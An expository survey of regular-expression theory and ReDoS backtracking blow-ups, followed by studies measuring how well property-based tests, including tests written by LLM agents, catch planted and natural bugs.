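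### What the extensions break

Many modern regex engines allow backreferences. In `((a|b)*)\1`, the `\1` matches the same text as the first group, so the whole regex accepts any string of a's and b's written twice, such as "abab". A finite automaton can't recognize exactly these strings, because the first half may be too long to store in any fixed number of states.

Freydenberger (2011), in *Extended Regular Expressions*, proved that equivalence and containment are undecidable for regexes with backreferences, even if each regex uses only one variable to store text. A tool can still compare two regexes by trying every string in order of length. It will eventually find a difference if there is one, but will run forever if the regexes are equivalent. The same is true of two parsers written in an ordinary programming language, if both always finish. In either case, however long the search runs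 without finding a difference, it shows only that the two agree on the inputs tried so far.

Comparing regexes remains decidable with some other extensions. Lookaround, which inspects the text next to a position without consuming it, adds no sets of strings that an automaton couldn't handle. Neither do intersection ("matches both of these") and complement ("matches anything but this"), though they let a short regex stand for an enormous automaton. Nogami, Nakamura and Terauchi (2026), in *Hardness of Regular Expression Matching with Extensions*, note that with complement the number of states can grow as a tower of powers, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height grows with the regex's length. In the worst case, this makes comparison infeasible in practice.

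### How a backtracking engine spends its time

Two regexes that accept the same strings can take very different amounts of time to match. A backtracking engine follows one route through the automaton at a time, and when it gets stuck, it returns to its latest choice, such as whether to repeat a loop once more. Bhuiyan and colleagues trace the design to a 1994 library by Spencer. The design suits backreferences because an engine on a single route always has a record of what each group has matched.

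Consider `(a+)+$` on a string of $n$ a's followed by a "b". The inner `a+` takes one or more a's, the outer `+` repeats the group, and `$` requires the text to end there. The final "b" makes that impossible. But the engine finds this out separately for every way of dividing the a's into groups. With three letters there are four ways: aaa, aa·a, a·aa and a·a·a. In general there are $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring letters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so the number of ways is

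$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2}_{n-1} = 2^{n-1}.$$

Thirty letters can be divided in 536,870,912 ways. (The engine also tries stopping before the last "a", which brings the total to $2^n - 1$.) At 100 million divisions a second, 30 letters would take about five seconds, 40 letters an hour and a half, and 50 letters 65 days.

Slower growth can still do damage. In `a*a*b`, on $n$ a's with no "b", the first star can take any number of letters $i$ and the second any number $j$ of those that remain. The engine looks for a "b" after each combination, so it looks

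$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}(n-i+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

times, which is roughly $n^2/2$.

| Number of a's | `a*a*b` | `(a+)+$` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 66 | 512 |
| 20 | 231 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 496 | 536,870,912 |
| 20,000 | about 200 million | a number with 6,021 digits |

The last row of the middle column is close to a real case. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) points out that quadratic growth was enough to cause the outages at both Stack Overflow and Cloudflare. Cloudflare's regex contained `.*.*=.*`, which has the same two adjacent loops as `a*a*b`. Stack Overflow's had a single loop, `[\s\u200c]+$`, for spaces at the end of a line. The engine started at each of about 20,000 spaces and read to the end of the run, where it found another character instead of the end of the line. This took about 200 million checks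 in total.

This kind of slowness generally appears only when the match fails. Berglund, van der Merwe and le Roux (2026), in *Selective Memoization for Efficient Backtracking Regular Expression Matching*, give the example of `(a|a)*`, which is fast on a string of a's because the first route succeeds, but takes exponential time on the same string with a "b" at the end. A property test that generates only valid inputs can therefore pass every time without revealing the problem. Random invalid inputs are hardly better, because thirty random letters are all a's only about once in $3 \times 10^{42}$ draws.

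### Recognising the dangerous regexes

Analyzing a regular expression's automaton can detect a vulnerability without first finding, by chance, a string that triggers it. *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues, 2017) gives exact criteria for two kinds of blow-up in matching time.

Matching can take exponential time if some state has two different routes back to itself that read the same text $s$. Each copy of $s$ doubles the number of routes, so $k$ copies give $2^k$. In `(a+)+`, after reading one "a", the automaton can read the next by extending the current group or starting a new one, and it ends up in the same state either way.

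Matching takes at least quadratic time if a state $q$ loops on $s$, can also move on $s$ to a second state $q'$, and $q'$ loops on $s$ as well. The engine then has to try every point at which it could cross from $q$ to $q'$. Let $T(k)$ be the work of rejecting $k$ copies of $s$ from $q$. The engine can stay at $q$, which leaves $T(k-1)$, or cross to $q'$, where it still has to read the rest, so

$$T(k) \geq T(k-1) + k + 1.$$

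Adding this up gives about $k^2/2$. In `a*a*b`, $q$ is the first star and $q'$ the second.

In both cases there must also be some text that leads the automaton to $q$ and some text that makes the match fail afterwards. An attack string consists of the first text, many copies of $s$, and then the second text. So an analysis that finds the structure can also supply an input that demonstrates it.

According to *Analyzing Catastrophic Backtracking Behavior in Practical Regular Expression Matching* (2014), the work done on failed matches always grows either polynomially or exponentially. An algorithm can determine which, and the degree of any polynomial growth, in time proportional to the cube of the automaton's size. Checking equivalence, by contrast, is infeasible in the worst case.

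However, the answer is exact only for a simplified engine that explores every route. The regex `(.|.)*`, where the dot matches any character, has the doubling structure but never fails to match, so a real engine never has to go back. Berglund and colleagues knowingly count such patterns as slow, reasoning that few people have a use for them. Wüstholz and colleagues add that real engines build their automata in different ways, and some avoid the repeated work, so a correct analysis of the automaton can still raise a false alarm about the software.

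Backreferences cause errors in the other direction. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, examine `(a*)\1b`, which has only one loop and so passes the classical criteria. On $n$ a's with no "b", the group first takes all the letters and then gives them back one at a time. Once it holds $k$ letters, with $k$ at most $n/2$, the engine has to compare all $k$ with the text that follows. Those comparisons add up to

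$$1 + 2 + \cdots + \frac{n}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{8}.$$

The classical theory assumes that each step takes a fixed time, but matching a backreference takes longer as the captured text grows.

### Matching without going back

In 1968 Ken Thompson published a matching method that removes the problem for classical regexes instead of detecting it. The method follows all routes at once. After each character, the engine records which states the automaton could be in, but not how it reached them, and works out the next set of states from that set. On 30 a's, all 536,870,912 divisions for `(a+)+$` lead to the same state, so the engine keeps one entry for all of them.

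The set can never have more than $m$ entries if the automaton has $m$ states. For a given regex, the work per character therefore has a fixed limit, and the total time is at most proportional to the length of the text. Nogami and colleagues give the bound as $O(nm)$ for a regex of length $m$ and a text of length $n$. The bound holds for every input, including those an attacker picks, which no amount of sampling could establish.

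A backtracking engine can get the same guarantee by recording each pair of state and text position from which it fails, and never trying that pair again. There are only about $nm$ pairs, but storing them all can take a lot of memory. Berglund and colleagues show that it is enough to record failures for at least one state on every loop. Java has recorded some failures since version 9, but it skips inner loops, so the running time of `((a|a)*)*` still blows up.

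Both methods depend on treating two routes to the same state as interchangeable, which they aren't with backreferences, because the routes may have captured different text. Schmid (2019), in *Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, notes that matching then becomes NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast for every regex and every text is very unlikely to exist. However, Kumabe and Uezato found an algorithm for regexes that use a backreference at most once. Its running time is proportional to $n \log^2 n$, though the constant factor grows exponentially with the regex. For $k$ capturing groups, Nogami and colleagues prove that, assuming a standard conjecture, the exponent of $n$ can't be brought below $2k$ without making the running time grow explosively with the length of the regex.

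Specialists get these questions wrong too. Nogami and colleagues cite four cases in which other researchers refuted the claimed speed of a published algorithm for regexes with intersection or complement. They also found a flaw in a fifth algorithm, from 2007, after noticing that its claimed speed contradicted their own theorem, and they confirmed the flaw with a counterexample.

### What somebody has to supply

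Each of these guarantees is relative to a property or reference that a person chose first. For example, a date parser that always returns 1 January 1970 would pass three million tests that check only whether it returns a date without crashing.

Checking speed also requires a specification. Wüstholz and colleagues discuss a program that checks email addresses with `.+@.+\.[a-z]+`, whose matching time is worse than linear. The regex is safe there because the program first rejects anything over 254 characters, but the same regex could be a vulnerability in a program without that limit. Kumabe and Uezato describe a patch for a known ReDoS vulnerability. The patch made matching time linear, so it would pass a timing analysis, but it also changed which strings the regex accepts.

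Examples alone can't fill the gap, because infinitely many regexes fit any finite list of strings to accept and reject, including one that lists the accepted strings and rejects everything else. Çakar and colleagues report that, in practice, tools that build a regex from examples satisfy all of them and still miss the broader pattern the user intended.

The specification a person has to read may be far shorter than the code, though. For example, "Accept exactly the dates that the library accepts" is one line, and someone who has never seen a regex can understand it and object to it.

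## Property-based testing measured on planted bugs

A one-line property can replace reading the code only if it fails when the code is wrong. Nobody can say how often properties do this in ordinary software, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs. Researchers therefore plant bugs in a working program and count how many the tests catch. A test catches a planted bug, or mutant, if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. The share of mutants caught is the test's recall, also called its mutation score.

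Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is easier to measure. But *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators, rejects it because higher coverage does not always mean that tests find more bugs. A test can run a line of code without checking the result.

According to *Teralizer* (2025), applying results from planted bugs to real ones requires assuming that real faults are small departures from correct programs and that tests which detect simple faults also detect more complex ones.

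### A sorting test, and how shrinking works

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates property-based testing with a faulty sorting program. The program takes the first element of a list, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and puts the first element between them. Any other element equal to the first belongs to neither group, so the program drops it. For example, it turns `[14, -3, 7, 14]` into `[-3, 7, 14]`.

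The test generates lists of whole numbers. Like the sorting program that dropped half its elements, this program passes any test that checks only the order of its output. Jing and colleagues also check that the output contains each element as many times as the input does. The program then fails on every list that contains a repeated number.

The generator still has to produce lists with repeated numbers. If it drew ten numbers uniformly from the 2<sup>32</sup> values that fit in 32 bits, only about one list in 95 million would contain a repeat, compared with more than 99.9% of lists if it drew them from 0 to 9. Hypothesis favours small numbers, so it finds this bug easily.

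After a failure, Hypothesis shrinks the input by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. It can delete -3 and 7 from `[14, -3, 7, 14]`, because `[14, 14]` still fails. It can't also delete a 14, because a list of one number passes. Lowering only one of the 14s would also make the test pass, so it lowers both together and ends at `[0, 0]`. Someone who sees that `[0, 0]` came back as `[0]` can probably guess what is wrong without reading the program.

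### Fifty times as many bugs per test

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their property-based tests into 12 kinds. They also planted bugs in 40 projects and ran the projects' own tests. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many of these bugs as the average unit test, a conventional test that usually checks one piece of code on a few chosen inputs.

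This comparison is per test, so it doesn't show that a project's property-based tests catch more bugs in total than its unit tests, since there may be far more of the latter. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advantage remained after Ravi and Coblenz controlled for coverage, which suggests that property-based tests don't do better simply because they reach more of the code.

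Three kinds of test were over 19 times more effective than the others: those that looked for exceptions (the errors a program raises when something goes wrong), checked whether a collection contained an item, or checked the type of a result. This is surprising because a type check tests very little of what a program should do. One possible explanation is that small arbitrary changes to code often make it crash or return the wrong type of value. A type check would miss a bug that makes a date parser swap the day and month, because the parser would still run and return a date.

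Of the planted bugs that the tests caught, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs. A bug that affects one input in seven has a 95% chance of appearing in 20 independently drawn inputs, while a bug that affects one in a hundred has an 18% chance. Most of the bugs caught therefore probably affect a large share of inputs. The 76% figure excludes bugs that the tests never caught, so it doesn't justify stopping at 20 inputs.

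### PBT-Bench and its rarer bugs

Jing and colleagues wanted bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. PBT-Bench has 100 problems drawn from 40 Python libraries, with 365 planted bugs in all. A language model proposed the bugs, and the researchers reviewed them. Each bug had to meet several conditions:

- it breaks a rule in the library's documentation, but the library's existing tests still pass;
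- it lies at least two calls below the functions that users call directly;
- it always appears on a definite set of inputs, which Hypothesis can generate without files, clocks or network connections;
- a reference generator, based on the documentation alone, finds it within the allotted number of examples.

The researchers also tried each problem on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, and dropped or redesigned any problem in which both models found every bug in a single attempt. In the final set, 87 bugs require at most one special condition on the input, 184 require several at once, and the other 94 involve rules that span several function calls.

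AI agents, language models that can read files and run commands, wrote the tests. Each agent received a library containing all of a problem's bugs, along with the library's documentation and existing tests. To score the agent's tests, the researchers removed one bug at a time and counted it as found if some test failed before the removal and passed afterwards. This rule penalizes broad tests, because a test that runs into two bugs still fails when only one is removed and so gets credit for neither.

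Jing and colleagues gave each agent one of two prompts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked for a test that fails because of a bug and did not mention property-based testing. No agent used Hypothesis under this prompt. In the property prompt, they told agents to use Hypothesis with 200 examples per test and to write at least five tests covering the documentation as a whole. They ran eight models three times under each prompt and later added Claude Opus 4.8.

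| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt (%) | Bugs found, property prompt (%) | Problems with every bug found, property prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 83.4 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3 | 81.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2 | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 38.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8 | 58.1 | 41.0 |
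| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4 | 54.3 | 25.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1 | 42.1 | 21.0 |

The first two columns compare example tests with property-based tests, but the prompts also set different goals. Under the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in about 97% of problems and then usually stopped. When the researchers removed the advice on which properties to look for, but kept the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation, Opus 4.8 still found 81% of the bugs. Much of its gain may have come from the instruction to be thorough. Grok 4.1 Fast did significantly worse with the property prompt.

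### Why the agents missed bugs

Jing and colleagues sampled 160 failures under each prompt and sorted them with a rule-based program. Under the open-ended prompt, 59% of the failures came from tests that expected a wrong answer, and 32% came from tests whose few fixed inputs missed the bug.

Under the property prompt, the most common problems were in the generators. In 31% of failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. For example, one bug appeared only when two values were equal, and the agent's test discarded every case where they were equal. In another 31%, the generator drew from an unsuitable range. One test chose a cache's expiry time from all integers, so it almost never picked one of the few seconds that mattered. Tests like these can run all their examples and pass, so a developer who sees only the result can't tell that anything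 is missing.

Under the open-ended prompt, the agent made a different mistake when testing a calendar library. It checked the library's output by reading it back with the same buggy parser that had produced it.

No combination of model and prompt found either of two bugs in more than one of its three runs. One is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that can be searched in both directions. Updating one such dictionary with another replaces the first one's contents instead of merging the two. About 70% of generated inputs expose this bug once a test makes that call, but the agents rarely made it, and generating more inputs would not help without such a test. The other bug is in a library that reads and writes TOML, a configuration file format. It appears only if a file splits one table into at least three sections with other tables in between.

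Different models and prompts often missed different bugs. The best single combination of model and prompt found 317 of the 365 planted bugs in at least two of its three runs. All sixteen combinations of the original models and prompts together found 363.

### The rerun with Claude Opus 5

Shukla and colleagues later tried two methods on PBT-Bench with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. In the specification-driven method, the agent writes down rules from the documentation before it opens the code. In the code-driven method, it looks for properties in the code, although on this benchmark it also had the documentation. The specification-driven agent found 321 bugs (88%) and the code-driven agent 309 (85%).

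Together, the two methods found 342 of the planted bugs, or 94%, including 288 that both methods found. Their findings overlapped much less when Shukla and colleagues tried the methods on newly generated applications.

These scores are higher than any single configuration's in the original study, but Shukla and colleagues gave their agents internet access. Jing and colleagues blocked internet access when they ran Opus 4.8 in the same coding tool, Claude Code, so that the model couldn't look up the libraries' correct code. Opus 4.8 found 79% of the bugs.

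### What 88% is a percentage of

An 88% recall on PBT-Bench does not mean that property-based tests would catch 88% of the bugs in ordinary software, because every bug in the benchmark has some property that exposes it. Jing and colleagues note that many real bugs don't meet the benchmark's conditions, including faults in how a screen looks and faults that depend on a database's contents or the order of network messages. Removing the problems that two models had fully solved has the opposite effect, lowering the scores by leaving harder bugs. It is unclear which effect is larger.

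The benchmark also leaves out the core encoding and decoding functions of its libraries, because a simple property, that decoding an encoded value returns the original, would catch their bugs too easily. So these scores may understate how easy it is to test a parser that comes with a matching writer, at least for bugs that the two don't share.

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) ties planted bugs even more closely to properties by running the correct function and then changing its output to violate a chosen property. This is a good way to find out whether a test checks that property, but real bugs may not violate it.

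Planting a bug also requires starting with a correct program and correct documentation, so these scores don't measure how well the tests catch mistakes in the specification, such as a date format that the users never wanted.

Comparisons between tests probably carry over to real software better than the percentages of planted bugs caught. Jing and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation between detecting planted bugs and detecting real ones.

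### A small test on natural faults

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, used naturally occurring bugs instead of planted ones. In HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, 21 of the reference solutions fail a much larger set of tests that other researchers wrote later. Tanaka and colleagues kept the 16 whose faults involved boundary values, speed or unusual input structures, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests and example tests for each.

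Property-based tests and example tests each detected 11 of the 16 faults, and together they detected 13. Only the property-based tests caught a slow Fibonacci program, because they went up to the 100th number while the examples stopped at the 35th. The test failed by running out of time, so the property it checked, that the result is never negative, contributed little to the detection. A program that mishandled zero and negative numbers was caught only by the example tests, because every property-based test for that problem started at 1.

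Both approaches missed a bug in a program that computes $2^n$ modulo $p$. When $n=0$ and $p=1$, the program returns 1, but the correct answer is 0 because dividing by 1 leaves no remainder. A generator could easily produce these two values if its author allowed them.

Before counting, the researchers removed 7 of 146 property-based tests and 48 of 468 example tests because they were incorrect. A developer would have to do the same. With only 16 faults, the study can't establish which approach is better, but it gives a reason to use both.

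### Writing wrong programs to find weak properties

A property that is too weak will pass wrong programs, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built a tool called PROBE to look for such programs deliberately. Let $S$ be the set of correct input-output pairs, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets that two valid properties accept. Then

$$S \subseteq A_1 \cap A_2 \subseteq A_1.$$

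Adding a valid property never lets more wrong programs pass, and it may rule some out. For sorting, a program that replaces any list with 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies "the output is in order", and a program that reverses the list satisfies "the output has the same elements as the input". Requiring both properties rules out both programs.

In PROBE, one AI agent writes a property-based test. Once the test passes on the real function, a second agent tries to write a wrong function that also passes, such as a sort that drops its last element. If it succeeds, PROBE uses the wrong function to strengthen the property. This repeats until the second agent fails or reaches a round limit.

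Li and colleagues measured how many of 695 planted bugs in 82 functions the tests caught. Tests that the model Qwen3-80B wrote on its own caught 68%, and tests it wrote within PROBE caught 78%. PROBE raised the share caught by six percentage points for GPT-5 and by five for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a separate comparison, turning off the search for wrong programs lowered scores by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the model.

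An automatic tool planted these bugs without choosing them to violate a particular property, and this avoids one of PBT-Bench's biases. But automatic changes sometimes leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and no test can catch those. Some of the 22% that went uncaught may be such changes.

One function labels the first and last items in a sequence, and the planted bug labelled every item as the last. A model's ordinary test checked the first label and the length of the output, so the buggy code passed. PROBE's test exposed the bug by requiring that the "first" and "last" labels together number exactly two.

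PROBE also found bugs that nobody had planted. Li and colleagues checked its findings by hand and reported 56 to the developers of Python and other widely used software, who confirmed 45. In one, the cryptography library wrote out a name in a form that its own parser rejected, because the organisation field was a single space. Nobody knows how many bugs PROBE missed in the same code, so its recall can't be calculated from these results.

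Stronger properties can also be wrong. Three PhD students reviewed 20 tests from each of four methods and judged all 20 of Claude Code's valid, along with 19 of PROBE's and 13 of the tests DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote alone. PROBE's invalid test checked a function in the algebra library SymPy. The function is documented as returning "<" if $a < b$, from which PROBE inferred that $x^2$ should rank below $x^3$. But the function sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and it correctly treats those two as equal.

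## Property-based testing of newly generated programs

Researchers plant bugs in correct programs, but a program newly written by a language model may never have had a correct version, because the model can misinterpret a requirement and implement that misinterpretation consistently. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that a model may fill gaps in an incomplete request with plausible but wrong behaviour. Researchers can't measure recall, the share of these faults that tests catch, so they count the faults that tests report and determine which are real.

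### Programs that had already passed their tests

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, examined programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for HumanEval and MBPP+, another benchmark of short Python problems. Of the programs that passed their unit tests, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed model-written property-based tests. MBPP+ also has a hidden test suite, and 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that passed both the unit tests and the hidden suite still failed a property-based test.

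These rates could be misleading if a model tests its own code differently from other code. A model that misreads a problem while programming may misread it again while writing the properties, and its own programs would then pass too easily. Holloway and colleagues therefore had different models take turns writing the properties, and found that self-bias did not explain the failure rates. But swapping the writers can't reveal a misreading that all the models share, and it doesn't prove that any given property is correct.

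When the researchers checked failures by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. If a hidden test takes its expected answer from a faulty reference solution, a program with the same fault passes. A property written from the problem description doesn't depend on the reference solution, so it can catch the fault in both the reference solution and the program.

An earlier study of weaker models, *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), found that 18–23% of solutions by StarCoder and CodeLlama failed their properties outright and another 30–32% satisfied them only partly. The properties also omitted 9–13% of the constraints.

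### Repairing a program until its properties hold

Failed properties can also guide a model while it is still writing the program. He, Shao and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* to break what they call a "cycle of self-deception". Suppose a model writes a program to factorise numbers into primes, but the program wrongly lists each prime only once and returns `[2, 3]` for 12. If the model repeats the mistake when it writes the test, the expected output will also be `[2, 3]` and the program will pass. A test that multiplies the returned factors together gets 6 instead of 12, which exposes the error without anyone having to work out the correct factors first.

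In their example, the properties are that the product of the factors equals the input and that the factors are in order. A program that returned `[3, 4]` for 12 would satisfy both. Also requiring every factor to be prime would leave only one possible answer, because each number has only one prime factorisation.

In Property-Generated Solver, a system by He and colleagues, one agent writes the program and another tests it. The testing agent derives properties from the problem description, turns them into code, and discards any check that rejects the correct examples supplied with the problem. It then writes an input generator. If the program fails, the testing agent picks a failure with a small input and reports the input, the wrong output and the broken property. The programming agent tries to fix the program, and the cycle repeats until everything passes or the budget runs out. The researchers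 also tried choosing failures that ran as much of the code as possible, but these were often less useful, perhaps because the model failed to follow the long sequence of steps.

On problems that models found hard to solve directly, this system solved 23.1% to 37.3% more than earlier methods that relied on example tests. These are relative gains, so if an earlier method solved 40 of 100 problems, this system would solve about 49 to 55.

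Just telling an agent to use property-based testing seems to do much less. In *agentic testing* (September 2026), Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the compression format Zstd 160 times under each of 26 prompts. Agents told to use property-based testing, or the Rust library proptest, passed all the hidden tests more often than agents with no testing instructions. Agents told to use QuickCheck or Hegel, two other property-based testing libraries, did so less often. Luu warns against reading much into how the prompts ranked, and agents given the prompt "Make no mistakes", which was included as a joke, also did better than those with no instructions.

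Many of the tests were too simple to help. In 63 of the 160 QuickCheck runs, the agent checked only one property, and its random bytes mostly reached the code that rejects invalid files. Only ten of the agents asked to use fuzzing generated random inputs with a valid structure, but five of those ten found real bugs. Agents also often got the order of the bits wrong and then tested with palindromes, which read the same in both directions.

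### Tests that inherit the code's errors

He and colleagues did not fully separate the tester from the code. The prompt in their paper for writing the checks includes both the problem description and the candidate program, and a tester that has read a program may mistake its faults for intended behaviour. This can happen even when no agent is deliberately exploiting its tests.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked language models to write small Python functions from short requests that left out how to handle some unusual inputs. One function, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, limits a number to a range. The researchers' rules, which the models writing the code never saw, required an error if the lower limit was above the upper one. A model wrote the function as `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which doesn't check for this. As a result, `clamp(5, 10,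 0)` returns 10, and a tester who works out the expected answer from the code will record 10 as correct.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for 24 faulty functions under four conditions:

| What the tester received | Faulty functions caught |
| --- | --- |
| The request, with a reminder to test edge cases | 7 of 24 |
| The same, plus the faulty code | 0 of 24 |
| The request and the list of rules | 24 of 24 |
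| The same, plus the faulty code | 24 of 24 |

These tests used fixed inputs and expected outputs, but an agent that reads a property off the code can make the same mistake.

The perfect scores partly reflect what the rules contained. A programmer with only the request could reasonably have made `clamp` swap the two limits, so the tester with the rules knew something the code's author did not. On HumanEval problems, whose descriptions are more complete, testers with rules caught 13 of 22 faulty programs and testers without them caught 14. The advantage of the rules also varied between setups. Without the rules, Sonnet 4.6 caught 18 of one set of 30 faulty functions, but it caught all 30 when the researchers reran the test through a different service. The fall from seven to zero doesn't depend on the rules, because the researchers changed only whether the tester saw the code.

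Property-based tests written from the request alone caught 28 of those 30 functions. But two of the 15 sets of tests also rejected the correct reference program, because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII. The rules required errors only for empty strings and invalid characters.

Having a model write the rules does not fully solve this. With rules that Sonnet 4.6 derived from the requests, the tests caught 47% of the faulty functions and raised no false alarms. When the researchers told the model to focus on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty function but also failed 33% of the correct ones. For example, one of the model's rules required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so a test rejected a function that accepted "iv".

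Mathematical proof has the same weakness if a model writes the statement to prove. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming problem and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a formal specification, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Some of these still passed because the specification either was too weak to expose the bug or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate methods, including one in which the model first worked out the expected behaviour from the problem alone, did not fully fix this.

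### Twenty-five generated applications

A tester who never sees the code can't use it to find likely weak points. Shukla and colleagues' specification-driven agent, which they had also run on planted bugs, writes its first properties from the requirements, then reads the code to look for inputs that might break them. It can add properties at that stage, but its instructions forbid using the code to decide what correct behavior is. The code-driven agent in the comparison received only the code and could test only properties explicitly stated in it.

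Shukla and colleagues ran both methods on 25 applications from the ViBench benchmark, including imitations of GitHub, Instagram and Discord. Claude Opus 4.6 had built 15 of them from product requirements documents, and Claude Opus 5 had built the other ten. Opus 5 wrote the tests for both methods.

The tests exposed 169 candidate bugs. Both agents found 70 of them, the specification-driven agent alone found 56, and the code-driven agent alone found 43. Their totals, 126 for the specification-driven agent and 113 for the code-driven agent, are not significantly different. The specification-driven agent wrote 566 tests and the code-driven agent wrote 1,384. However, the specification-driven agent's prompt also told it to concentrate on a few important properties, so its efficiency may not come from the requirements.

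The bugs that only one method found were of different kinds:

| Kind of fault | Specification-driven only | Code-driven only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling of unusual or invalid input | 9 | 21 |
| Calculations, searches and other logic | 15 | 8 |
| Stored data in a wrong or outdated state | 19 | 5 |
| Operations that overlap or stop partway | 7 | 4 |
| Access, identity and untrusted content | 6 | 5 |

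In the photo-sharing application, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. The specification-driven agent tested this for pairs of users with six different histories, and the application failed in one case, where the first user had asked to follow the second while the second's account was private. After the account became public, another attempt to follow it still returned "pending", because the function always returned the status of an existing request. Someone reading only the code would have had little reason to think this was wrong.

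In the source-control application, two people could save changes at the same time and both receive confirmation, but one person's change would disappear from the history. The code-driven agent had tested simultaneous actions in other parts of the code, where the documentation described some protection. The function that saved changes had no such documentation, so the agent had no claim to test.

The code-driven agent did better where two parts of a program handled a detail differently and the requirements didn't cover it. In an events application, the registration form checked a username exactly as the user typed it, but the database stored some Unicode characters in a standardised form. A user with a username containing those characters could register but then be unable to log in.

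Both methods found a bug in the chat application, but they proposed opposite repairs. The requirements and the server both allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank, but a separate piece of code reported to the app that this was forbidden. The code-driven agent suggested changing the server to match that code, which would have made both violate the requirements. The specification-driven agent correctly kept the server's behaviour.

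### How far to trust the count

A separate Opus 5 agent decided which failed tests revealed bugs and which of those bugs were duplicates. It was not told which method had produced each test, but the same model had written all the tests. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the bugs it identified and judged all of them real, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. If those 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence upper limit on the share of identified bugs that were mistakes would be about 11%.

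The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many bugs both methods missed. The code-driven agent found 70 of the specification-driven agent's 126 bugs, or 56%. If it found the same share of all the bugs, there would be

$$\frac{113}{70/126} \approx 203$$

in total, of which 34 escaped both. This is probably too low, because some bugs are easy for any method to find. Indeed, when Shukla and colleagues ran each method two more times and reviewed all the results together, the number of distinct candidates rose to 270.

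Neither agent clearly found more candidates. The specification-driven agent found 131, 115 and 123 in its three runs, and the code-driven agent found 118, 130 and 131. But the share of candidates involving input handling differed consistently, at 26–27% in each of the specification-driven agent's runs and 42–48% in the code-driven agent's.

In a stricter experiment, the agents could not change their properties after writing them. Agents that wrote properties from the requirements alone found 78 candidates, and agents that wrote them from the code alone found 117, so the code is evidently a useful source of properties. Still, 41 of the 78 were bugs that the agents working from the code had missed.

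### Whether people can review the properties instead

A list of properties is much shorter than an application, and Shukla and colleagues suggest that people could compare that list with the requirements instead of reading all the code. Their agent keeps its properties in plain English so that people can check them, but the researchers did not test how accurately people do this.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers a similar task. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a model-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the result, much like the property in a property-based test. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, about as well as guessing. Their average confidence was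 about four out of five in both cases.

One function returned the distinct values that two lists had in common. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returned `[1]`, but the assertion expected `[1, 1]`.

Plain-English explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Participants did worse with inaccurate explanations than with accurate ones, and inaccurate explanations made them more confident than no explanation.

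Running a test can expose this type of mistake, because the incorrect assertions all rejected some correct results and would eventually raise a false alarm. Assertions that are too weak raise no alarm. In another of Kaufman and Murali's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than some threshold, but the assertion checks the result only when the function returns true, so a function that always returned false would pass. Participants tended to rate assertions as more complete when they could catch more of the planted bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

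Reviewers of new programs would have a harder job in one respect, because they couldn't assume that the function was correct, as Kaufman and Murali told participants to do. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models may make fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch. The experiment also didn't measure how well the same people would have found faults by reading code, so reviewing properties could still work better than that.

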